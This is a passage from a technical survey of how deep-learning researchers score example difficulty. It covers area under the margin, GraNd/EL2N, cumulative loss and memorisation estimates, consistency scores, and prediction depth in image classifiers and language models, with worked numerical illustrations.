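With two classes the margin is $\ln\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$, so the AUM is 2.38 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.07 for C and -1.93 for D. The order is the same as for confidence, but margins have no upper limit. When a probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99, confidence barely changes, while the margin rises from 2.9 to 4.6.

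The score relies on the same conflict that makes a network forget the cat labelled "dog". Updates on the many correctly labelled cats keep its "cat" logit ahead for most of training, so its AUM is strongly negative. The "dog" logit for a dog of an unusual breed also starts behind, but updates on other images oppose it less, and it eventually overtakes the others. Margins at single epochs don't show this difference reliably. Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one correctly labelled and one mislabelled image. The margins crossed several times, but their running averages separated after the first few epochs.

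A ranking still needs a cut-off, and zero doesn't work. When Pleiss and colleagues gave wrong labels to 40% of CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had negative AUMs. So they add a class that doesn't exist. From *N* examples in *c* classes, they choose $N/(c+1)$ at random and give them all the label $c+1$, which makes the fake class about as large as the average real one. With the 45,000 CIFAR-10 images that they used for training, this means about 4,090 images. The fake class has no common features, so the network can raise its logit only by memorising those particular images, much as it has to memorise wrong labels. (Random labels from the real classes would sometimes correct an example that was already mislabelled.)

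The threshold is the 99th percentile of the AUMs in the fake class, and the method flags every example outside that class whose AUM is at or below it. The method can't assess the images used for the fake class, so Pleiss and colleagues repeat the procedure with a different selection. Both runs stop before the first drop in the learning rate, roughly halfway through normal training, so together they take about as much compute as one full run. Stopping early also keeps the network from memorising the wrong labels, which would raise the margins of the mislabelled examples.

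When wrong labels were common and spread evenly over the classes, the method's precision and recall were consistently at least 90%. They were lower on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class set of small images) when few labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, a network trained without the flagged images had a test error of 34.5%, compared with 35.5% for one trained on all the correctly labelled images and no others. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that the method also removes images that were mislabelled or ambiguous in the original dataset. If so, some flagged images have labels that the experimenters didn't change, and better accuracy after removal doesn't show that every flagged label is wrong.

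The method does badly when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose 40% of birds are labelled "dog" and the rest are labelled correctly. The network then learns to give a typical bird a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog", so a mislabelled bird has a margin of only about -0.4. The fake class still gets a probability of only about 1 in 11, and its margins are much lower, so most mislabelled birds pass the threshold. On CIFAR-10 with mistakes of this kind, removing flagged images cut the test error from 23.7% to 10.3% when 20% of labels were wrong, but only from 43.7% to 41.3% when 40% were. This matters outside synthetic tests because human annotators also tend to confuse particular pairs of classes.

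### GraNd and EL2N

Confidence and AUM average over a whole row of the trajectory matrix. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted scores from a single early column. They asked how much the training of all the other examples would change if one example were missing from a batch. An update is a sum of gradients, one per example, so removing an example with a small gradient can't change much. Their first score, GraNd, is the expected length of that gradient at time *t*:

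$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x,y;\theta_t)\big\rVert_2$$

The expectation is over training runs with different seeds. Paul and colleagues prove that removing an example changes how fast the loss falls on any other example, by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. The constant is the same whichever example is removed, so gradient lengths can rank examples by their greatest possible influence. Actual influence may be much smaller, since large gradients can cancel each other out.

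The second score, EL2N, drops the gradient with respect to the parameters and keeps only the error in the output:

$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert p(x;\theta_t) - y\big\rVert_2$$

Here *p* is the list of predicted probabilities, and *y* is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With cross-entropy loss, $p - y$ is the gradient with respect to the logits. EL2N therefore approximates GraNd if the gradients of the logits with respect to the parameters are roughly orthogonal and similar in size. Paul and colleagues report that this approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs.

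With two classes, EL2N on a single network is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. With more, it also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class probability 0.4. The score is 0.85 if one wrong class gets the other 0.6, and 0.63 if all nine share it equally. So for the same $p_y$, an example scores higher when the network confidently favors one wrong class than when it is unsure among many.

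Scores from one checkpoint of a single run are a poor basis for ranking examples. At checkpoint 2 of the invented matrix, B scores 0.85 and C scores 0.42, so B looks harder. At checkpoint 3 the order reverses, with B at 0.57 and C at 0.85. Forgetting and relearning happen at different times in different runs, so averaging over seeds removes much of this variation. Paul and colleagues found that gradient lengths from one run did not identify useful examples, but averages over several runs did. They use ten runs for every score and report little benefit beyond ten to twenty.

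Computing the scores takes more compute than "early" suggests, because ten runs of 20 epochs come to 200 epochs, the length of one complete training run in Paul and colleagues' experiments. The method does save compute when the runs would happen anyway, for example in a search for good training settings, and Paul and colleagues show that scores from such a search work as well.

Averaging doesn't separate hard examples from mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10 images with the highest EL2N scores tend to be blurred, show their subject from a strange angle or have an unexpected background. When Paul and colleagues randomised 10% of the labels, the affected images also tended to have high scores. This is one reason the highest-scoring images are not always the best ones to keep, even though removing the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 doesn't reduce accuracy.

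### Scores before any training

The original version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* made a more surprising claim, that GraNd could select useful examples even when computed on a randomly initialized network, which has learned nothing about the labels. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that the score mostly measured the norm of the input, meaning the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel values.

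For a linear classifier this is easy to show. The gradient for one example is the output error multiplied by the input, so its length is

$$\lVert \nabla_W\, \ell\rVert_2 = \lVert p-y\rVert_2\,\lVert x\rVert_2$$

If an untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, the first factor is about 0.95 whatever the example's label, so the ranking depends only on the size of *x*. Deep networks are more complicated, but Kirsch found strong rank correlations between input size and GraNd at initialisation in three implementations on CIFAR-10.

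He then tested the scores by removing data, using an updated version of the original code and a new implementation of his own. Neither GraNd at initialisation nor input size did better than removing images at random, but EL2N and GraNd from later in training worked. GraNd after 20 epochs gave results much like those the original paper had reported for initialisation, because of a bug. When step 0 was requested, the checkpoint-loading function in the software library that Paul and colleagues used loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the scores reported as "at initialisation" had come from trained networks.

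Paul and colleagues accepted the finding and published a corrected version, which states that the scores at initialisation do not perform well. However, its discussion still says that pruning works "sometimes even at initialization", and an appendix still gives a correlation of about 0.75 between single-run and ten-run GraNd scores at initialisation, which may come from the faulty calculation. The case for averaging doesn't depend on that figure, because EL2N scores from epoch 10 also improved with averaging.

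### Summed loss and memorisation

Recent work uses the same kind of average to estimate how far a network has memorised an example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation by leaving out one example and keeping the rest of the training set fixed:

$$m_i = q_i^{\text{with}} - q_i^{\text{without}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that a newly trained network classifies example *i* correctly. If networks trained on the hairless cat always classify it correctly, but only 10% of those trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.9. Computing this score directly for 50,000 images means retraining without each image in turn, several times per image to estimate the probabilities accurately.

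Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, propose cumulative sample loss (CSL) as a substitute. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which uses CSL to find examples that break misleading patterns in a dataset, gives it as

$$\text{CSL}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i,\theta_t)\big)$$

with the loss measured at the end of every epoch.

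The values for the four examples are 0.16, 0.50, 0.71 and 2.07. CSL measures nearly the same thing as confidence, because $e^{-\text{CSL}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities in a row and confidence is their ordinary mean.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* describes the leave-one-out calculation as computationally prohibitive, and the main attraction of CSL is that it needs far less computation. Ravikumar and colleagues report that CSL is 10,000 times faster than methods based on retraining and adds no overhead. The claim of no overhead holds only for losses recorded in the training batches, but even a separate pass after every epoch takes far less computation than training thousands of networks.

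Ravikumar and colleagues connect CSL mathematically to both learning time and memorisation. A later paper, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, starts from the observation that networks tend to learn highly memorised examples late. An example learned late has a high loss for longer, so its CSL is higher. But a high CSL indicates memorisation only if two further conditions hold.

A high CSL goes with a high memorisation score only if the network eventually fits the example. D has by far the highest CSL, but if the network still gets D wrong after training on it, both probabilities in Feldman's definition are close to zero, and so is the memorisation score. When a network fits all its training data, the first probability, that of getting the example right after training on it, is 1. The memorisation score is then the probability of getting the example wrong without having trained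 on it.

For late learning to indicate memorisation, the network must also learn the example from that example itself. It may learn what Maini and colleagues call complex examples late, but from other examples of the same type, so these would have a high CSL and little memorisation.

As evidence for the link, Ravikumar and colleagues report high cosine similarity between CSL and memorisation scores. Cosine similarity is a weaker test than correlation because it doesn't subtract the averages, so two lists of positive numbers can score highly without being related. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.89 and a correlation of zero. Paul and colleagues compared EL2N at epoch 20 with memorisation scores for 1,015 CIFAR-100 images and saw no correlation. The two results are compatible, because EL2N uses one early point in training and CSL uses the whole run, and 1,015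 images are only about 2% of the training set. They still suggest that early error is a poor guide to what a network will eventually memorise.

Other proxies measure how the loss responds to small changes in the input. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, by Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, averages the curvature of the loss around each example over the epochs. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and proves bounds on this score in terms of memorisation and learning time. Such bounds limit how far the quantities can diverge, but they don't guarantee that the quantities rank examples in the same order.

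Memorisation is also a privacy risk, because an attacker may be able to tell from a network's output that a particular record was in the training data. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, predict which records are exposed from the spread of their losses during training, measured as the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles. The spread is 0.68 for B, 0.52 for C and D, and 0.16 for A. Steady improvement also increases the spread, which may help for this purpose, because we would expect a large fall in loss if the network had memorised a record. B's high score would be a false alarm if the network had learned B from other examples.

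Of the 1% of CIFAR-10 images that this score ranked as most exposed, the LiRA attack could identify 61% as training data with very few false positives. LiRA needs much more computation because it trains many additional networks for comparison. It is an imperfect standard, since Pollock and colleagues found that LiRA and a similar attack agreed only partly on which images were most vulnerable.

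## Consistency scores and prediction depth

Most of the scores described so far come from runs that train on the example, so they mix generalisation with memorisation. The consistency score avoids this by leaving the example out of training. Prediction depth is the number of layers in a trained network that an input passes through before the prediction stops changing.

### Accuracy without the example

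Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, start from the consistency profile of an example *x* with label *y*:

$$C_n(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{|D|=n}\Big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\}) = y\big)\Big]$$

*D* is a random training set of *n* examples, $D\setminus\{(x,y)\}$ is the same set without the example, and *f* is the answer of a network trained on it. The profile shows how accuracy on *x* grows as the network sees more of the other data. The consistency score is its average over training set sizes:

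$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_n\big[C_n(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose the task is to recognise chairs. Even a small random sample contains several ordinary chairs, so a network trained on it will recognise another one. An iron throne has hardly any similar examples in the data, so accuracy on it stays low even when the sample size *n* is large.

Averaging over training set sizes matters because a single size separates only some of the examples. Many hard examples score near 0 when the training set is small, and many easy ones score near 1 when it is large. Jiang and colleagues found that the single size whose ranking best matched the averaged score was 10% of the training set for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10, and 40% or 50% for CIFAR-100.

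Estimating the profile on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training sets for every image at every size would require about 2.5 trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues reduced this number by using only nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and testing each network on all the images left out of its training set. They trained 2,000 networks per size, or 18,000 per dataset. An image's accuracy is therefore averaged over about 1,800 networks at the 10% size and about 200 at the 90% size. This procedure required too much computation for ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images, so they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets and did not average over sizes.

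Fewer networks would have been enough. On CIFAR-10, 64 networks per size (576 in total) gave a ranking close to that from 1,000 separate networks per size. At a single size, a correlation above 0.95 required 512 networks.

The images with the lowest scores are mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. Networks sometimes classify them correctly less often than chance, even when trained on 90% of the data. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" as they hear more regular past tenses. More data strengthens the general pattern, which gives the wrong answer for exceptions.

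A consistency score therefore describes how an example relates to the rest of a dataset. Jiang and colleagues checked this by sorting the CIFAR-10 images into groups by score and training on about 400 images from each, so that typical images no longer outnumbered the others. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group passed 30% near epoch 50, whereas it had still been below 20% with the full dataset. Accuracy on the high-scoring groups rose more slowly than before. The top and bottom groups still differed clearly in accuracy, perhaps because typical images resemble one another while outliers can be unusual in many ways.

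### Learning speed as a cheap substitute

Counting how many similar images share an example's label is a poor shortcut to its consistency score when similarity is measured on raw pixels. None of the versions that Jiang and colleagues tried had a rank correlation with the score above about 0.15. Measuring distances between a trained network's internal representations worked better, especially when neighbours with a different label counted against the example, but the rankings depended heavily on how the distance was measured.

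Learning speed was the best proxy for the consistency score. On CIFAR-10, the probability of the correct class, averaged from the start of training to the current epoch, reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the score. This average is called "confidence" in dataset cartography and can be computed from one ordinary training run. Forgetting counts correlated slightly less strongly with the score and took more epochs to reach their best correlation.

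It isn't obvious that this should work, because learning speed describes an example that the network trains on, while the consistency score describes one that it never sees. An equation in *Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) suggests why they agree. After one small step of gradient descent, the network's output on *x* changes roughly as follows:

$$f_{t+1}(x) \approx f_t(x) - \eta \sum_{i} K_t(x, x_i)\,\nabla \ell_i$$

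Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training example *i* with respect to the network's output, and $K_t(x,x_i)$ measures how similarly the outputs on *x* and $x_i$ respond to changes in the parameters. If many training images have the same label as *x* and a large $K_t$ with it, their updates push the network's output on *x* toward the correct label, whether or not *x* is in the training set. The network therefore learns *x* quickly when it trains on it, and *x* gets a high consistency score, which is measured with *x* held out.

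*K* changes during ordinary training, and this strengthens the effect. George and colleagues trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-10 from the same starting parameters, one normally and one with a rescaling that kept *K* almost constant. They split the images into ten groups by consistency score and compared the copies at equal average training loss. The high-scoring groups were ahead in both copies, but by more in the normal one. So learning speed correlates with consistency partly because of how networks usually train, and the correlation of 0.9 may not hold for a very different training method.

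### Memorisation as a difference between two accuracies

Estimating Feldman's leave-one-out memorisation score for 50,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use random subsets instead, and the estimator of Jiang and colleagues builds on theirs. If network $h_k$ trains on the examples in subset $I_k$, the estimated memorisation of example *i* is

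$$\tilde m_i = \Pr_k\big[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i\in I_k\big] - \Pr_k\big[h_k(x_i)=y_i \mid i\notin I_k\big]$$

They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, always on 70% of the data. Every network helps to estimate every example's score, on one side of the subtraction or the other. For *t* networks, Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error is at most

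$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

where *p* is the smaller of the share of data used and the share left out, here 0.3. This puts the typical error below 0.035 for 4,000 networks and below 0.05 for 2,000.

The second term of the memorisation score is the consistency profile at a training-set size of 70%. When networks fit all their training examples, the memorisation score is one minus this consistency, so the two rank examples in opposite order. This may not hold if the networks fail to fit some of those examples.

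CIFAR-100 contains a case of this kind, the picture that appears once with the label "girl" and once with the label "baby". A network has to make the same prediction for both copies. Suppose it predicts "girl" half the time when trained on both copies, and always when trained on only the "girl" copy. The "baby" copy is in 70% of the training sets, so accuracy on the "girl" copy after training on it is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. A network trained on only the "baby" copy predicts "baby", which is wrong for the "girl" copy. Suppose a network trained on neither predicts "girl" 40% of the time. Accuracy on the "girl" copy without training on it is then 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. For comparison, suppose networks classify a picture of a fallen bottle correctly every time after training on it and 25% of the time otherwise.

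| Image | Accuracy with the example | Accuracy without it (consistency) | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy labelled "girl" | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Fallen bottle | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The duplicate is harder than the bottle according to the consistency score, even though it has the lower memorisation score. Stopping training early can also make memorisation scores too low. Garg and colleagues found duplicated images that networks do memorise, and suspect that Feldman and Zhang's scores miss them because their networks had not trained long enough to memorise everything.

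Duplicates with the same label cause a different problem. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score measures generalisation, because it depends on whether the network can classify an example from the rest of the data. Suppose two nearly identical images share a label and resemble nothing else, and a network classifies them correctly only after training on at least one of them. The estimator gives each image a memorisation score of only about 0.3, because its near-duplicate is in 70% of the training sets that exclude it. Under the original leave-one-out definition, the near-duplicate is always in the training set, so the score is zero even though the network has memorised the pair.

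The subset estimate also only approximates the leave-one-out score. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) calculated the leave-one-out score for 150 random CIFAR-100 images and found a rank correlation of 0.71 with the estimate. Substitutes that need less compute agreed much less closely with the leave-one-out score. Feldman and Zhang describe their estimators as essentially as accurate as leaving out single examples. This seems too strong given the 0.71 correlation, though 150 images is a small sample and noise in either score would lower the correlation.

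High memorisation scores are common. Feldman and Zhang found 18,099 CIFAR-100 images with scores above 0.25, and about 32% of ImageNet with scores of at least 0.3. Some of these images are mislabelled and others are unusual, and many of the unusual ones help the network with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang identified these by measuring how much including each training image changed accuracy on each test image. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 strongly linked pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on those 888 test images from 72% to 45%. The strongest links were mostly between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which exaggerates the benefit. However, more than 80% of the links were weaker, typically between images that looked alike but weren't from the same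 series.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster way to estimate memorisation scores. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only the last layer on thousands of random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images now had memorisation scores above 0.25. The frozen layers had already trained on every image and had placed the memorised ones near others of their class, so most of the memorisation had happened in those layers.

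### How prediction depth works

A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it to the next. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) uses the representations in a trained classifier to estimate where in the network the answer to a given input becomes fixed.

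1. Run all the training images through the network and store their representations at a series of layers. The raw pixels count as layer 0.
2. Run the image of interest through the network and store its representations too.
3. At each layer, find the 30 training images with the nearest representations and take the most common label among them as that layer's answer.
4. Find the earliest layer from which this answer and all later ones match the network's own final classification. That layer is the prediction depth.

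A probe is a classifier that predicts the label from an intermediate representation. An example's prediction depth is the first layer from which every probe agrees with the network's final prediction. If the probes at layers 0 to 5 predict "deer", "bird", "aeroplane", "bird", "bird", "bird", and the network's final prediction is "bird", the prediction depth is 3. The "bird" at layer 1 doesn't count because the prediction changes at layer 2. The true label isn't used, so misclassified examples also have a prediction depth.

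Baldock and colleagues used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They tested three architectures on each dataset: the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG16, and a simpler network with seven fully connected hidden layers. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 250 networks on random 90% samples, so each image was held out about 25 times, and another 25 networks on the full training set. Average prediction depth was lowest on Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, roughly the expected order of difficulty. Images with high prediction depth tended to be mislabelled or confusing to look at.

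### Depth, consistency and learning time

When Baldock and colleagues plotted the consistency score of held-out images against their average prediction depth, the images with low depth split into two groups. Networks almost always got one group right and almost always got the other wrong. To explain the second group, Baldock and colleagues introduced the consensus class, the answer that most of the networks give, and measured the share of networks that give it:

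$$C^*(x) = \Pr\big[f(x) = \hat y(x)\big]$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the consensus class. If 24 of 25 networks classify a photograph of a bird as an aeroplane, $C^*$ is 0.96, while the consistency score is at most 0.04.

Prediction depth sets an approximately linear lower limit on $C^*$. This limit was observed in plots, not proved, and its slope varies with the dataset and the network. Nearly all networks give the same answer for held-out images with a low depth, and that answer is usually correct. For images with a high depth, agreement can be low or high. The depth in one network also predicted how much 24 other networks would agree, so a single training run can give some of the information that would otherwise require an ensemble.

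Images with a higher prediction depth also had later learning times on average, in all the datasets and architectures tested. Baldock and colleagues define learning time as the first training step from which the network's prediction stays the same until the end of training. Toneva and colleagues instead used the step at which the network's prediction was first correct.

The parallel between training steps and layers is clearest when labels are wrong. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomised. Early in training, the network assigned many of the mislabelled images to their original classes, and it learned the random labels only later. In the finished network, probes in the earlier layers likewise tended to give the original class, while those in the later layers gave the random label.

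In VGG16, predictions on CIFAR-10 test images that settled in earlier layers also tended to be harder to change. Average prediction depth had a correlation of -0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest, whichever class is correct. The correlation was -0.69 for the input margin, an estimate of the smallest change to the pixels that would change the prediction.

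Baldock and colleagues then tested whether reducing the margin would push predictions into later layers. They trained VGG16 to tell horses from deer, using very small steps, no random batches and a loss function that doesn't reward confidence. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the network separated its training images only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the late separation might come from the small margin, the altered training or a worse network. They don't claim to know which.

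### Different kinds of difficulty

An image can have different prediction depths in networks that trained on it and networks that didn't. Comparing the two depths gives four extreme types of image, which Baldock and colleagues illustrate with CIFAR-10 birds.

| Depth when held out | Depth in training | Type | Birds of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
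| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

This comparison can separate the ordinary cat labelled "dog" from the correctly labelled hairless cat, which forgetting counts could not do. A network that hasn't trained on the first cat will classify it as a cat after only a few layers, but one that has trained on it needs many layers to reach "dog". The hairless cat is likely to have a high depth in both networks. The types still don't identify wrong labels with certainty, because a correctly labelled bird that looks like an aeroplane shows the same pattern of depths as an aeroplane mislabelled "bird". Rare animals and blurred photographs can also fall into the same type, and Baldock and colleagues warn that filtering out "noisy" examples could remove rare groups from the data.

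For the 100 held-out images closest to the "ambiguous unless the label is given" corner, the full network was right 25% of the time, while the probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. This shows that later layers can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. It doesn't provide a way to improve predictions on new images, because finding such images requires their prediction depth in training, and therefore their labels. The selection also favours images that networks associate with the right class in early layers but finally misclassify, so an early probe was bound to do well on them.

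### What a probe can establish

Prediction depth depends on the probe as well as the network. Baldock and colleagues compared probes with 3, 10 and 30 neighbours in VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and found that their accuracy barely changed. This is only weak evidence that prediction depth is stable, because average accuracy can stay the same while predictions for individual images change. In the example above, if a different number of neighbours changed the single "aeroplane" at layer 2 to "bird", the depth would fall from 3 to 1.

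The type of probe matters more. Logistic regression, which draws straight boundaries between classes, could separate the entire CIFAR-10 training set after the first convolution of VGG16. With this probe, nearly every training image would have a very low depth, making the measure useless for comparing them. On held-out images, logistic regression was still more accurate than nearest neighbours until the classes had formed tight clusters in the late layers. The nearest-neighbour probe therefore detects the point at which images of one class have moved close together, well after information about the class is first present.

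Baldock and colleagues interpret a low prediction depth as meaning that the network has effectively made its prediction after a few layers. But some images have a depth of 0, so their nearest neighbours in raw pixels already match the final prediction before the network has computed anything. The probe can match the final prediction this early because of how the data look. Testing whether the network uses that information at that point, or reaches its prediction later by another route, requires changing the representation and observing the effect on the output.

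With these limits, prediction depth can serve as one of several descriptions of difficulty. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a visual tool that shows prediction depth alongside the share of an image's neighbours with a different label and how much human annotators disagree.

### Prediction depth in language models

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds an update to a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, at every position in the text. At the end, a matrix $W_U$ converts the hidden state into one logit per token. The logit lens applies this last conversion to an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers had nothing to add:

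$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}[h]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that is part of the model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this works poorly on several models, partly because earlier layers encode information differently from the last one. On some models the lens mostly returned the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens first translates the hidden state:

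$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Each layer *ℓ* has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Belrose and colleagues fit both to make the predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible, without changing the model. The fitting doesn't use correct answers, so the lens can't learn the task from labels.

Prediction depth is the number of layers after which a model's top prediction stops changing. In Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, it correlated with learning time, the earliest of 143 evenly spaced checkpoints from which the model's answer stayed fixed. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from 0.16 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.66 on PiQA, which asks about everyday physical situations. When prediction depth was measured with the logit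 lens instead, the correlation was lower on eight of the eleven sets and negative on two.

Both measures track when the final answer becomes fixed, whether it is right or wrong, so these correlations don't necessarily link layers to the learning of correct answers. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the final model was right only 21.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, yet the correlation was 0.50. The margin may explain the correlation, because a final answer that is far ahead of the alternatives will probably also be on top at slightly earlier checkpoints and slightly earlier layers.

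Belrose and colleagues tested the lens causally. At layer 18 of a smaller Pythia model, they found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, then removed those directions from the model's own computation. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that strongly affected the lens also affected the model. So the lens uses information that the later layers also use. This doesn't establish that the model has finished computing an answer once the lens can decode it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of models, makes the same objection to the logit lens, that its evidence is correlational.

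The choice of lens alone can change the layer at which a prediction appears. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the tuned lens with the logit lens on 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer model. After the seventh layer, the correct next token ranked first 19.0% of the time under the tuned lens and 10.8% under the logit lens. After the final layer, both figures were 39.0%. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer for about 47% of positions (the sum of the shares that first reached it at each layer), so for about 8% it ranked first at some layer but not at the last. Prediction depth ignores these temporary successes because it counts only from the last change in the prediction.

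A prediction can also settle early simply because the predicted token is common. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. If the model's final prediction is a word such as "the", the early guess may match it before the model has made much use of the context. They also found that in multi-token answers to factual questions, the first token needed more layers than the rest, presumably because it narrows down what can follow.

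*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applies the idea to text that a model is generating. It defines a token's settling layer as the earliest layer from which the top prediction stays the same through the last layer. The share of tokens that settled in the final quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models tested. Some of this variation may come from how well a lens can read each model.

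*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) treats late settling as a sign of effort. Its "deep-thinking ratio" is the share of generated tokens whose predicted probabilities come close to their final values only in the deepest layers. For example, if the deep region of a 40-layer model starts at layer 34, and 50 of the 200 tokens in a text settle there, the ratio is 0.25.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no evidence that models compute more deeply on questions that need more steps of reasoning, or on mathematics problems that people rate as harder. This is a reason for caution about treating depth as a measure of effort. However, the test used only 20 examples per level of difficulty, so it could have missed a small effect. It also defined difficulty by properties of the problem, whereas Belrose and colleagues defined it by when the model's answer settled in training.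 A problem that takes a person many steps may not take the model many layers, especially if the model answers from a superficial cue.

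## How far difficulty depends on the model and the run

Every score described so far comes from particular networks in particular training runs. If a network learns a photograph late, the photograph may be hard for any classifier, this kind of network may handle it badly, or the order of the batches in that run may have delayed learning it. Researchers separate these explanations by repeating the training with new seeds and with other architectures. Scores from different networks agree well on which examples are very easy or very hard, but much less on the order of those in between.

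### A shared learning order

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of the same network with different seeds and checked whether they got the same examples right at the same stage of training. For *N* networks trained for *e* epochs, they define the agreement on an example *x* with label *y* as the share of networks that classify it correctly:

$$\text{TPa}^e(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i^e(x)=y\big]$$

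Suppose ten networks each classify 600 of 1,000 images correctly. If all the images are equally hard and the networks make their mistakes independently, all ten will be right on only about six images. If the networks have learned the same 600 images, all ten will be right on those 600. Real networks were much closer to the second case. When 27 copies of ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet, within a few epochs most images were classified correctly by either almost none of the copies or almost all of them. Further training moved images from the first group to the second. The same pattern appeared on smaller image datasets and on 39,000 programming questions.

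Averaging an example's agreement over the epochs gives its accessibility score, which is high if networks learn the example early. On ImageNet, the scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, even though AlexNet's error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then learned others. Hacohen and colleagues also split the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained a group of networks on each part. The groups learned the examples in a shared test set in almost the same order, even though their training images were different.

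### Data without a shared order

Agreement did not hold on three kinds of data: artificial striped patterns in 12 overlapping classes, random points from two overlapping clouds, and photographs of small mammals with randomly shuffled labels.

Hacohen and colleagues measure how far agreement splits into two peaks by subtracting the squared skewness and 1 from the kurtosis of its distribution. The result is 0 if agreement takes only two values and 2 if it follows a normal distribution. During training on the mammal photographs, it never rose above 0.22 with the correct labels but was always at least 1.07 on the training images with shuffled labels, even though the networks eventually learned all of those images.

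The last result fits the previous section's explanation that a network learns an image quickly when updates on similar images push its output the same way. Shuffling the labels removes this agreement between updates, so each network has to memorise the images one by one, and nothing favours a particular order. If this is right, the order in which networks memorise the mislabelled and isolated examples in an ordinary dataset should also vary between runs.

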